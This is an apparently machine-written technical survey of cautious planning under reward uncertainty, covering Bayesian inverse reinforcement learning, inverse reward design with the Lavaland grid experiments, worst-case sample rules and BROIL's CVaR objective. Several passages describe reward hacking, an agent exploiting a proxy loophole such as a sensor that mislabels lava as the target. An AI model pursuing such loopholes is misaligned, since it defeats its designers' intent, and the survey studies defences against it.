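# Cautious planning when the true reward function is uncertain: inverse reward design, BROIL and ambiguity aversion

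## Acting when the true reward function is uncertain

A reward function assigns a number to everything an artificial agent can do in every situation, and planning software looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The resulting behaviour can only be as good as the function. People who write reward functions by hand leave things out, and programs that infer them from watching people have little evidence. Either way, the evidence usually leaves several possible functions, called candidate rewards. Cautious planning covers rules for acting sensibly without knowing which candidate is right. Machine-learning researchers have proposed several such rules, and economists have a parallel, older literature on choice under unknown probabilities.

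The appropriate amount of caution depends on the stakes. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) contrasts a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Neither machine has learned whether driving over the new thing is bad. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum can probably carry on.

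### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state, and randomized otherwise. The return of a policy is its total discounted reward under one reward function, averaged over the random starting state, transitions and actions.

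One piece of bookkeeping makes the later arguments short. The occupancy measure of a policy records, for each state and action, how often the policy visits that state and takes that action there, with later visits discounted. If an agent is certain to take some action in some state at step 0 and again at step 2, and never otherwise, then with γ = 0.9 that entry is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Write the occupancy measure as a long list of numbers u, and the rewards as a list r in the same order. Then

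return = u · r,

that is, multiply the lists entry by entry and add up. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this splits the return into a part that does not depend on the reward at all and a part that is linear.

Many methods also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as the type of ground. A candidate reward is then a list of weights w, and a planner needs only a policy's discounted feature counts μ to compute its return, μ · w. For example, a route with discounted counts of 12 for paving and 3 for grass has a return of −24 if the weights are −1 and −4, but −9 if the weight on grass is really +1. The linear assumption is less restrictive than it seems, since the features can be complicated functions of the raw input.

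### How demonstrations yield a distribution over rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning runs planning backwards: it starts from behaviour and looks for the reward behind it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a problem of probability. They begin with a prior distribution over reward functions and treat each action of a demonstrator as evidence. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, under a candidate reward R. Their model of the demonstrator is

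P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum over all actions b.

Under this softmax rule, the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The parameter β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches one. The reward posterior is the distribution over candidate rewards given the observed actions. We compute it by multiplying the probabilities of those actions together for each candidate, multiplying by the prior, and rescaling so that the results sum to one.

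Suppose two candidate reward functions, H1 and H2, are equally likely beforehand, and a person takes the left of two paths. The left path is worth 1.1 more than the right one under H1 and the same under H2. With β = 1, the person would choose the left path with probability 0.75 under H1 and 0.5 under H2, so the posterior probability of H1 is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. With β = 3, the same choice would raise it to about 0.66, so the posterior depends on what the analyst assumes about the person as well as on what the person did.

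Real problems have far too many candidates for this kind of sum, so researchers usually draw samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step, the sampler proposes a small change to the current candidate. It accepts the new candidate if its posterior probability is higher, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. Because the sampler uses only this ratio, it doesn't need the constant that makes the posterior sum to one, which is hard to compute. In the long run the walk visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability, so a list of visited candidates can approximate the whole distribution. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 samples this way for a small grid of cells, discarding the first 500 steps and keeping every fifth one after that.

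The process is slow mainly because each proposed reward poses a new planning problem. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) avoids most of this planning by inferring Q-values first, since rewards can be computed from Q-values in one step of arithmetic, while computing Q-values from rewards requires planning. It also replaces the random walk with a fitted approximation. On 100 random grids of 64 cells, its 90% intervals contained a cell's true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. Such overconfidence might be tolerable for a planner that uses only the average reward, but a cautious planner depends on the unlikely, unfavourable candidate rewards that an overconfident posterior underrepresents.

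Demonstrations are one of several sources of evidence about the true reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed using a reward function written by an engineer as another.

The evidence rarely singles out one reward, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three elementary reasons. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with anything the expert does. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Third, the same behaviour can be optimal under two very different rewards. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the third reason with an expert who keeps returning to a state where the chosen action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any of the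 three states would explain this behaviour.

The softmax model removes some of this ambiguity. A constant reward would make the demonstrator act at random, so consistent behaviour is evidence against one. But behaviour determines the reward's scale only in combination with β, because doubling every reward while halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, also notes this equivalence. Another ambiguity remains no matter how much data is available. Take any function Φ of the state and add Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)] to the reward, where s′ is the next state. This raises the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula and cancels. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a short proof for a closely related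 model.

Rewards that differ in this way rank all policies identically in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so the difference is harmless there. But Skalse and Abate prove that once the transition probabilities change, even slightly, rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as their measure of distance allows. Agents often have to act where nobody gave demonstrations, and there the candidate rewards can make different actions optimal.

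### Averaging over candidates ignores their spread

The obvious way to use a reward posterior is to choose the policy with the highest average return. Ramachandran and Amir showed that this is the same as planning for the mean reward. Let R be the uncertain reward and E the average over the posterior. The occupancy measure u depends on the policy and the world but not on R, so it comes out of the average:

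average return = E[u · R]

= u · E[R].

The second line is the return under a single reward function, the mean of the candidates. A planner can therefore average the rewards at the start and discard the posterior, so any two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same plan. For example, an action that gives a certain reward of 6 and an action that gives 20 with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4 are equally good by this standard, because both average 6.

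An agent that maximizes average reward across the candidate reward functions can ignore their spread only if it plans once, on fixed evidence. If it can ask questions or see more demonstrations first, the spread matters because information is worth more where the candidates disagree. Bajgar and colleagues use their posterior this way to choose the state from which to request the next demonstration.

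Planning for the mean reward also never requires choosing at random. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a proof that its corners are the deterministic policies. Expected return under the mean reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner. Choosing at random between two policies gives an expected return between their two returns, which cannot exceed the better one. When several actions tie for best, choosing among them at random gives the same expected return as always taking one of them.

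An agent that takes account of the spread therefore needs a different rule. A popular choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over only the worst share of outcomes. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two approaches on their grids, scoring policies so that 0 is the return of random behaviour and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. With samples from a slow but accurate method, the policy that maximized CVaR over the worst tenth of the posterior scored 2.2 points higher in that tenth than the policy for the mean reward, but 4.4 points lower on average across the posterior. Each underlying score has a standard error of between two and three points, so the gain is modest at best. Under the true reward, the two policies scored about the same, at 75.8 and 75.4.

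### Chance, risk and ambiguity

Brown and colleagues use the standard terms "aleatoric risk" for risk from random transitions and "epistemic risk" for risk from not knowing the true reward. A policy's expected return already averages over aleatoric risk. The two kinds of risk have different effects when an agent acts many times. If a robot slips on one run in ten, its good and bad runs even out over a year, but if it pursues the wrong reward, it gets every run wrong, and more runs won't correct the error without new evidence. This is one reason to be warier of averaging over a posterior on rewards than of averaging over random outcomes, though it is not decisive. For a single decision, someone who maximizes expected value will reply that a probability of 0.4 should count the same whatever its source.

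Economists also distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where no one has given a single probability or would trust one. Daniel Ellsberg's classic 1961 example is an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black. Many of the same people also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense if the chance of black is below one third, and the second if it is above one third, so no single probability fits both. In both cases, people prefer the bet with a known chance of winning, which is one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow".

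A reward posterior formally makes planning a problem of risk, because it assigns a probability to every candidate reward, but those probabilities are only as reliable as the prior, the choice of β and the softmax model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. A planner who doubts the posterior for these reasons may prefer to treat the problem as one of ambiguity. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep only the set of rewards that the evidence permits and put no probabilities on it. They give this lack of a distribution as their reason for choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. An agent with even a doubtful posterior has more information than that, and ignoring it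 entirely seems wasteful.

### A robot with three options

A small example is enough to tell the rules apart. A robot must choose once between route A, route B and waiting, which is option C. Its reward posterior contains two candidates, H1 with probability 0.6 and H2 with probability 0.4 (the weights from the two-path case above). The payoffs are:

| Option | Return under H1 (probability 0.6) | Return under H2 (probability 0.4) | Average return |
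|---|---|---|---|
| A: first route | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B: second route | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| C: wait | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A planner that maximizes mean reward takes route A, despite a 40% chance that the trip is worth nothing. Route A has the highest mean reward whenever the posterior probability of H1 is above 4/9, or about 0.44, and route B has the highest below that. Waiting never has the highest mean reward.

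The robot can also choose at random. There is only one state and one decision, so the occupancy measure is the list of probabilities of picking each option. If the robot takes A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected returns under the two candidates are (10p, 8(1 − p)). The average is 3.2 + 2.8p, which rises with p, so a planner that maximizes only the average sets p = 1 and always takes A.

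A cautious planner may choose differently. At p = 1/2 the expected returns are (5, 4), which beats waiting under both candidates. But once the coin has landed, the robot is on a single route that is worth nothing if the wrong candidate is true, whereas waiting is worth 3 under either candidate. Under which cautious rules is the coin toss better than any fixed choice? And under each rule, how bad or how likely does the worst candidate have to be before the robot gives up the average return of route A?

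## Inverse reward design and planning for the worst sampled reward

The simplest cautious rule scores each plan under every candidate reward and keeps the lowest score. For the robot with three options, the lowest score is 0 for routes A and B and 3 for waiting, so the robot waits if it has to make a fixed choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this rule in 2017 as the second half of inverse reward design. The first half starts with the reward function an engineer wrote and infers what else the engineer might have meant.

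### A written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward function, watch what the robot does with it in a few test settings, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. The finished function has been tested only in those settings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it the proxy reward and treat it as evidence about the true reward. They assume that the better the behaviour a proxy produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward, the more likely an engineer is to write it.

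"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She writes a reward function to make it hurry and keep off the grass, but she doesn't think of lava. The function still assigns a reward to lava cells because it assigns one to any sensor reading. A robot that treats that reward as correct may drive into the lava.

To state the assumption exactly, let μ(v) be the feature counts that a robot collects in the training environment when it plans with the weights v. If the true weights are w, this behaviour is really worth w · μ(v). The probability that the engineer writes the proxy v is then

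P(v | w) = exp(β w · μ(v)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · μ(v′)) over every proxy v′ that the engineer could have written. This is the softmax rule again, except that the choice is now an engineer's choice of a function and β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. The reward posterior then follows as it does for demonstrations.

The formula depends on the proxy v only through μ(v), the behaviour v produces in training. Two proxies with very different numbers are therefore the same evidence if they make the robot behave the same way in training.

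### Why the posterior on lava stays wide

Suppose the training map offers two ways to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over two cells of dirt and two of grass. Alice's proxy charges 1 for each dirt cell and 3 for each grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt route, at a cost of 6 instead of 8. Now consider a candidate for the true reward that also charges 1 for dirt but charges g for grass. Under this candidate the dirt route costs 6 and the grass route costs 2 + 2g. To keep the sum short, assume that β = 1 and that half of the proxies Alice could have written lead to each route. The probability that she writes one that leads to the dirt route is

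exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−2 − 2g)) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 2g)).

This comes to 0.88 if g = 3 and 0.12 if g = 1. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of g = 3 is 0.88, so the robot has learned a good deal about grass.

Suppose the candidate reward function also includes a penalty for each lava cell. Neither route crosses lava, so this penalty doesn't affect either route's total and doesn't appear in the formula. As long as the prior treats the grass and lava penalties as independent, the posterior for the lava penalty equals the prior. A robot that began with even odds on whether the lava penalty is 0 or 50 still has even odds, whatever penalty Alice's function gave lava. Raising β or testing longer on the same map doesn't change this.

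Similar algebra applies to reward hacking, where an agent collects reward through a loophole that the designer overlooked. Suppose two sensors detect the target and always agree in training. Their counts are equal on every training path, so the formula depends only on the sum of their weights. A weight of 1 on the first sensor and 0 on the second fits the evidence as well as the reverse. If the sensors give different readings on a new map, the candidate rewards assign different values there.

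But a wide posterior isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. If the prior on lava's weight is symmetric around zero, the posterior mean is also zero, and a robot that plans for the mean reward will act as if crossing lava carried no penalty. The method needs the inference to leave open the possibility that lava is terrible, and the worst-case rule to make the robot act on that possibility. The robot treats any other unfamiliar terrain the same way, including terrain that would have been valuable.

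### The normalizing constant

Z(w) is the hardest part of the model to compute. Each of its terms requires solving a planning problem to find out what a robot would do with a different proxy reward, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Z(w) also differs from one candidate to the next, so it doesn't cancel in the ratios that a Markov chain sampler uses. Statisticians call a posterior distribution with this problem doubly intractable.

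Without Z(w), a candidate that assigns a high reward to everything would seem well supported merely because it assigns a high reward to the behaviour Alice chose. Dividing by Z(w) corrects this by comparing Alice's choice with the alternatives under the same candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same constants to the features of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, because an equal factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels.

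"Inverse Reward Design" offers two approximations of Z(w). The first draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans with each, and adds up only those terms. Including the candidate w itself among the proxies helped in practice, probably because the behaviour that is best under w contributes about the largest term in the sum. A small random sample would often miss that term, underestimate Z(w) and so overrate the candidate.

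The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β, with the sum over all trajectories ξ,

where φ(ξ) stands for the feature counts of one trajectory. (With a continuous space of trajectories the sum becomes an integral.) The resulting posterior is the one that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of inferring rewards from behaviour, would produce from β demonstrations whose average feature counts are μ(v). In effect the robot plans with Alice's proxy on the training map, pretends that Alice demonstrated the result β times, and infers a reward from those pretended demonstrations. At β = 5 it pretends to have seen five. This turns inverse reward design into a problem that existing software can handle, and loses little if a proxy really is only a statement about good behaviour in training.

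### One minimum for the whole trip, or one for each step

With either approximation, the robot ends up with a list of weights w₁, …, w_N sampled from the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two ways to plan for the worst of them. The first takes one minimum over the whole trajectory:

choose ξ to maximize min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ).

The second takes a new minimum at each time step t, in the state s_t that the robot occupies:

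choose ξ to maximize Σ over t of (min over i of wᵢ · φ(s_t)).

The running example has only one step, so both rules tell the robot to wait. They come apart if the robot acts twice. Let each route and each wait pay the same amounts as before, every time, with no discounting:

| Plan | Return under H1 | Return under H2 | One minimum for the trip | A minimum at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
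| Wait twice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| A twice | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Taking both routes in turn is worth at least 8 under every candidate, and the first rule selects this plan. The second rule scores it at 0 because it applies H2 to route A and H1 to route B, even though no single candidate makes both routes worthless. The sum of the step-by-step minima can never exceed the minimum of the sums, so the per-step rule is at least as conservative as the first. In cases like this one, it guards against a reward function that the evidence has ruled out.

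The per-step rule has practical advantages. The robot can compute the minimum reward for each state once and give the resulting table to an ordinary planner as if it were a known reward, so a deterministic policy always suffices. The whole-trip minimum doesn't break down into rewards for separate states, so it needs a different method, such as a linear program. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a method related to the per-step rule. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows, and applies a risk measure over the posterior at every step. The risk measure can be the minimum or something milder, such as CVaR. With the minimum and known transition probabilities, the method reduces to the per-step rule.

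In a preliminary comparison of planning methods, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found another advantage of the per-step minimum: it was substantially more robust, and switching to it made the biggest difference. They hypothesize that this is because their inference is approximate. To be cautious about every kind of terrain, the per-step rule needs each kind to look bad in at least one sample, whereas a single minimum for the trip needs one sample in which all of them look bad.

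An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a map has three unfamiliar terrains, each of which looks bad in a sampled reward with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and the robot draws ten samples. The chance that every terrain looks bad in at least one sample is (1 − 0.8^10)^3, or about 0.71. The chance that all three look bad in the same sample, for at least one of the ten, is 1 − (1 − 0.2^3)^10, or about 0.08. A similar but less extreme problem can arise on a path that crosses only one of the terrains. A sample that gives lava a low reward may also give the target a very high one, and over the whole trip the gain can offset the loss.

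So the per-step rule partly makes up for a small sample by being too pessimistic elsewhere. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the quality of the posterior. With enough accurate samples, the whole-trip rule would detect the bad candidates without this extra pessimism and would not reject plans like "A, then B".

A less visible weakness of both rules is that their caution depends on the number of samples. If the robot in the one-step example draws three samples from its posterior, all three are H1 with probability 0.6^3, or about 0.22, and it then takes route A with no sign that anything is wrong. With ten samples this happens less than 1% of the time. Once H2 is among the samples, its probability has no further effect. Even if H2 had a posterior probability of only 0.01, a robot that drew 500 samples would include it, and therefore wait, more than 99% of the time. With a bell-shaped posterior,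 the minimum keeps falling as the number of samples grows. On average it is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean with 10 samples and 2.5 below with 100. A designer who increases the sample size to improve accuracy also makes the robot more cautious, perhaps without intending to. Both rules also depend on the reference point from which each candidate's rewards are measured.

### The Lavaland experiments

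Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps called Lavaland. The robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells, and the true reward favours reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured failure as the share of test runs in which the robot touches lava.

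Two of the four versions give the robot convenient features. In the side-effect version, each terrain has its own indicator, including lava, but the training map has no lava to activate the lava indicator. In the reward-hacking version, the robot has two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors agree throughout training. On the test map, one sensor registers a lava cell as grass and the other registers it as the target, so a robot that relies on the second sensor has a reason to seek out lava.

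The other two versions remove the indicators, because a designer who forgot about lava probably wouldn't have built an indicator for it. Instead, each cell produces 50 numbers, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on its terrain. The designer intends a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and turns this into a proxy in one of two ways. In the first, the designer fits a linear function from the 50 numbers to the intended reward, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the second, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns the intended rewards to the labels.

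In the versions with indicators, the robot that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the robot that took the proxy literally. In the reward-hacking version, it went straight to the target that both sensors recognized. With raw observations, the results were essentially the same, even though nothing in the robot's input was labelled as lava. Reward functions that implicitly penalize lava's unusual readings fit the training behaviour as well as Alice's own function does, so some of them appear in the sample, and taking the minimum selects them.

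All the methods did worse with the classifier. A classifier with only three terrain labels has to give one of them to lava, and it has a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target. The literal robot then heads for that cell. Inverse reward design also suffers, because its inference uses behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are a non-linear function of the raw numbers. It has to find a linear reward that reproduces this behaviour and also get the uncertainty about that reward right. Processing the input before inference can therefore discard the evidence that something is new.

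The experiments measure only whether the robot avoids lava, which is half of its task, so a robot that never left its first cell would get a perfect score. The experimenters also drew the proxy rewards at random or fixed them in advance, so the tests don't check whether real engineers make the kind of errors the model assumes. The authors note that the method treats the designer's errors as independent, when real errors may be systematic, and that it can't work if no reward in its hypothesis space is close to the true one. For instance, if the robot received the terrain as red, green and blue colour values, a linear function of those three numbers probably couldn't express the true reward.

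The grid experiments by Bajgar and colleagues give some idea of how much reward a planner can lose by avoiding the unfamiliar. Their demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. On their scale, the policy that is best under the true reward averages only about −4 over the worst tenth of the posterior, against 62 for the policy chosen to do well on this measure. The ideal policy does not avoid cells that no demonstration had visited, where negative rewards remain quite plausible under the posterior, so a cautious planner would reject it.

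### Collecting more evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with wrong objectives, and much of the later work uses the posterior to ask such questions. A robot that can find out whether lava is dangerous needn't keep assuming that it is. Suppose that, in the running example, waiting also revealed which candidate is right and left both routes open. The robot would then earn 10 with probability 0.6 or 8 with probability 0.4, an average of 9.2, on top of the 3 for waiting, so even a risk-neutral planner would wait.

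Designers can provide more evidence about the true reward by working in more training environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward function for each environment and treated each function as independent evidence about a common true reward, so the likelihoods multiply. They compared this with the usual practice of tuning one function for all environments, in user studies on grid maps and on motion planning for a robot arm. On average, participants took 51.4% less time, and the result had 69.8% less regret (the true return lost relative to the best possible behaviour) in environments they had not seen. In the grid study, participants could see the path that the true reward produced and had to reproduce it, which is easier than knowing what one wants in general. The advantage was greatest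 when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. The planner used the posterior mean, so the benefit came from better evidence rather than from caution.

A designer's preferred reward function reveals only which behaviour is best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a shopping assistant for flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. That choice doesn't reveal how much she dislikes them. The paper's method asks her to choose between two reward functions that ignore stopovers, one of which would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the daytime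 flight shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. Offering only a few reward functions at a time also makes Z(w) quicker to compute, since it sums over only those functions. In simulations with randomly chosen questions, these small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than the full method after as few as five questions.

The robot can also choose which environments to ask the designer about. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot search for an environment where the designer's answer would most reduce its uncertainty, and show it to the designer before deployment. These environments tend to be edge cases where the current reward fails. In a simplified driving task, where a car has to merge into the leftmost lane, this improved behaviour in unseen environments faster than ordinary revision did. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment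 Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) continues in this direction, using several environments and kinds of feedback so that the learned reward doesn't overfit to one setting.

### When the sources conflict

More evidence can also make the inferred reward less reliable when the sources conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a person who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Learning from her words and learning from her behaviour each give high confidence in a different reward. Multiplying the likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues do, gives every candidate reward a tiny value, because each is very improbable according to one source or the other. Rescaling these values then produces a posterior that may be meaningless. At least one source rests on a false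 assumption, so the sensible response is to become less certain.

Their method, multitask inverse reward design, does this through behaviour. It draws a random fraction b and creates a set of trajectories, with a share b from planning with the first reward and the rest from planning with the second. It then fits a single reward to the mixed set, and repeats the process to build a distribution over rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that every reward in this distribution produces feature counts between those of the two inputs. Following any of them therefore never gives a lower true return than following the worse of the two inputs. This holds for a planner with the same softmax randomness as the one that created the trajectories.

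The guarantee's drawback is that it excludes possibilities that neither input reward would lead a robot to act on. In the paper's cooking example, a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough that later becomes cake or toast. One input reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Under the basic method, the robot makes dough, which keeps cake and toast available but rules out pasta. A variant allows for errors in single features by also including rewards that take each weight from either input. One such reward gives nothing for cake or toast and 1 for pasta, so under the variant the robot leaves the flour alone. Either response could be right, depending on how badly the inputs might be wrong.

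The robot in this example compares each action with doing nothing. It calculates how much future return the action would make unattainable under each sampled reward, then subtracts the average loss from the action's value, rather than planning for the worst candidate. The robot is therefore careful about irreversible steps while it can still learn more, and it can begin a plan and stop just before the step that would close off an option. The worst-case rule doesn't account for later learning, so it applies the same caution to steps the robot could easily undo.

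### Caution while the robot is still learning

A robot that asks its designer questions may have to act before it has the answers. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore combines questions with cautious planning. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches and asks the designer to pick the best of several reward functions in each one. The posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next. Until the posterior is narrow, the robot plans either with the per-step minimum or with the average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

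On 12-by-12 grids with simulated answers, a robot that asked about a single environment behaved almost optimally after about 50 answers, but never identified the true reward exactly. A robot that asked about batches of environments identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the batch size. It needed about 40 answers when each new batch introduced features absent from earlier ones. In that experiment, while the robot was still very unsure, the cautious planner's returns varied about half as much across the posterior as those of a planner that used the mean reward.

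Liampas also compared four settings of the cautious planner: the per-step minimum over 10 or 100 samples, and the variance penalty with a weight of 1 or 100. The penalty with a weight of 1 did best on both lost return and variance, and converged fastest. With 100 samples or a weight of 100, the robot tended to stay close to where it started. These results come from one author's simulations on one kind of map, but they fit the arithmetic above, in which more samples produce a lower minimum.

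*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies caution during training rather than planning. It weakens the updates an agent learns from wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, start from the problem that Lavaland illustrates. They argue that the designer needs an explicit criterion for choosing among the policies implied by the rewards that fit the evidence. Their criterion relies on a centroid, a kind of average, of those rewards instead of the worst case.

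## Conditional value at risk over a reward posterior: BROIL and its policy-gradient version

A planner that takes the minimum over sampled rewards treats a candidate with probability 0.01 the same as one with probability 0.4 if both are in the sample. In 2020 Brown and colleagues proposed Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which accounts for these probabilities. It replaces the minimum with an average over a fixed share of the posterior, such as the worst 5%, and lets the user mix this tail average with the ordinary mean. The posterior can come from demonstrations, inverse reward design or any other method that produces a list of candidate rewards with probabilities.

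### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Fix a policy and let X be its return under the true reward. The agent doesn't know the true reward, so X is a random quantity: it equals the policy's return under candidate i with the posterior probability of that candidate. Two common measures describe the bad end of such a distribution. Both depend on a number α, usually between 0.9 and 1, and the remainder 1 − α is the tail share. (Some papers use α for the tail share itself, so that a small α means more caution.)

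Value at risk is the return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α:

VaR_α[X] = the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) ≥ α.

Route A from the running example returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. With a tail share of 0.5, its value at risk is 10, because the return is at least 10 with probability 0.6, which is more than 0.5. The value at risk would still be 10 if the return under H2 were −1,000 instead of 0, because it marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure how bad the returns inside it are.

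Value at risk is also hard to optimize. Suppose three candidate reward functions are equally likely, one policy returns 6, 6 and 0 under them, and another returns 0, 6 and 6. With a tail share of 0.4, each policy has a value at risk of 6, because each returns at least 6 with probability 2/3. An even mixture of the two returns 3, 6 and 3, so its value at risk is only 3. Value at risk can therefore have several local maxima, and an algorithm that only takes improving steps can stop at one that isn't the best. In general the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The example also shows that value at risk violates an axiom of what finance theorists call coherent risk measures, that pooling two risks should never make them look worse than they do separately.

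Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over the tail instead of marking its edge. For a continuous distribution it is the mean of X given that X is no higher than the value at risk. This definition fails for a discrete posterior. Route A with a tail share of 0.5 never returns more than its value at risk of 10, so the definition would give its overall mean, 6. The worst half of the posterior really consists of 0.4 of probability at a return of 0 and another 0.1 at a return of 10, which average to 2. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, which works for any distribution:

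CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) ),

where (y)₊ is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula tries out a threshold σ and subtracts a penalty for every candidate whose return falls short of it. For route A, σ = 10 gives 10 − (0.4 × 10) / 0.5 = 2, and no other threshold gives more. With a return of −1,000 under H2, the result would be −798.

Under CVaR, unlike value at risk, a mixture of policies never scores below the weighted average of its parts, so an algorithm can improve a policy step by step without getting stuck before it reaches the best one. The same property can make a randomized policy attractive. In the example with three candidates, each policy has a CVaR of 1 and the even mixture has a CVaR of 3.

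### The objective and the linear program

BROIL looks for the policy that maximizes

λ · E[X] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[X],

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent plans for the mean reward. At λ = 0 it considers only the tail, which Brown and colleagues warn against even in dangerous settings, since a driverless car that considers only improbable accidents might never merge onto a busy highway. X can also stand for the return minus what a demonstrator would have earned under the same candidate.

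The program searches over occupancy measures rather than policies, because returns are linear in them. A list of non-negative numbers u(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies a balance condition in every state s:

Σ over a of u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ over s′, a′ of P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′).

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s. On the right, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum counts discounted arrivals from elsewhere.

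The return under candidate i is then Rᵢ · u, where Rᵢ lists that candidate's rewards. The mean return is the sum of these returns weighted by the posterior probabilities pᵢ. For the CVaR term, the program needs (σ − Rᵢ · u)₊, which bends at zero and so isn't linear. The standard remedy is to add a variable zᵢ for the shortfall under each candidate and require

zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢ · u and zᵢ ≥ 0.

The complete problem is to choose u, σ and z to maximize

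λ Σ pᵢ (Rᵢ · u) + (1 − λ) ( σ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α) )

subject to the balance condition and the two inequalities. Since shortfalls lower the objective, the solver makes each zᵢ as small as the inequalities allow, which is exactly the positive part of σ − Rᵢ · u. Anyone who implements the method should check the sign of the last term. The standard form in the paper's appendix adds the shortfalls, and with that sign the solver could raise its score without limit by inflating z.

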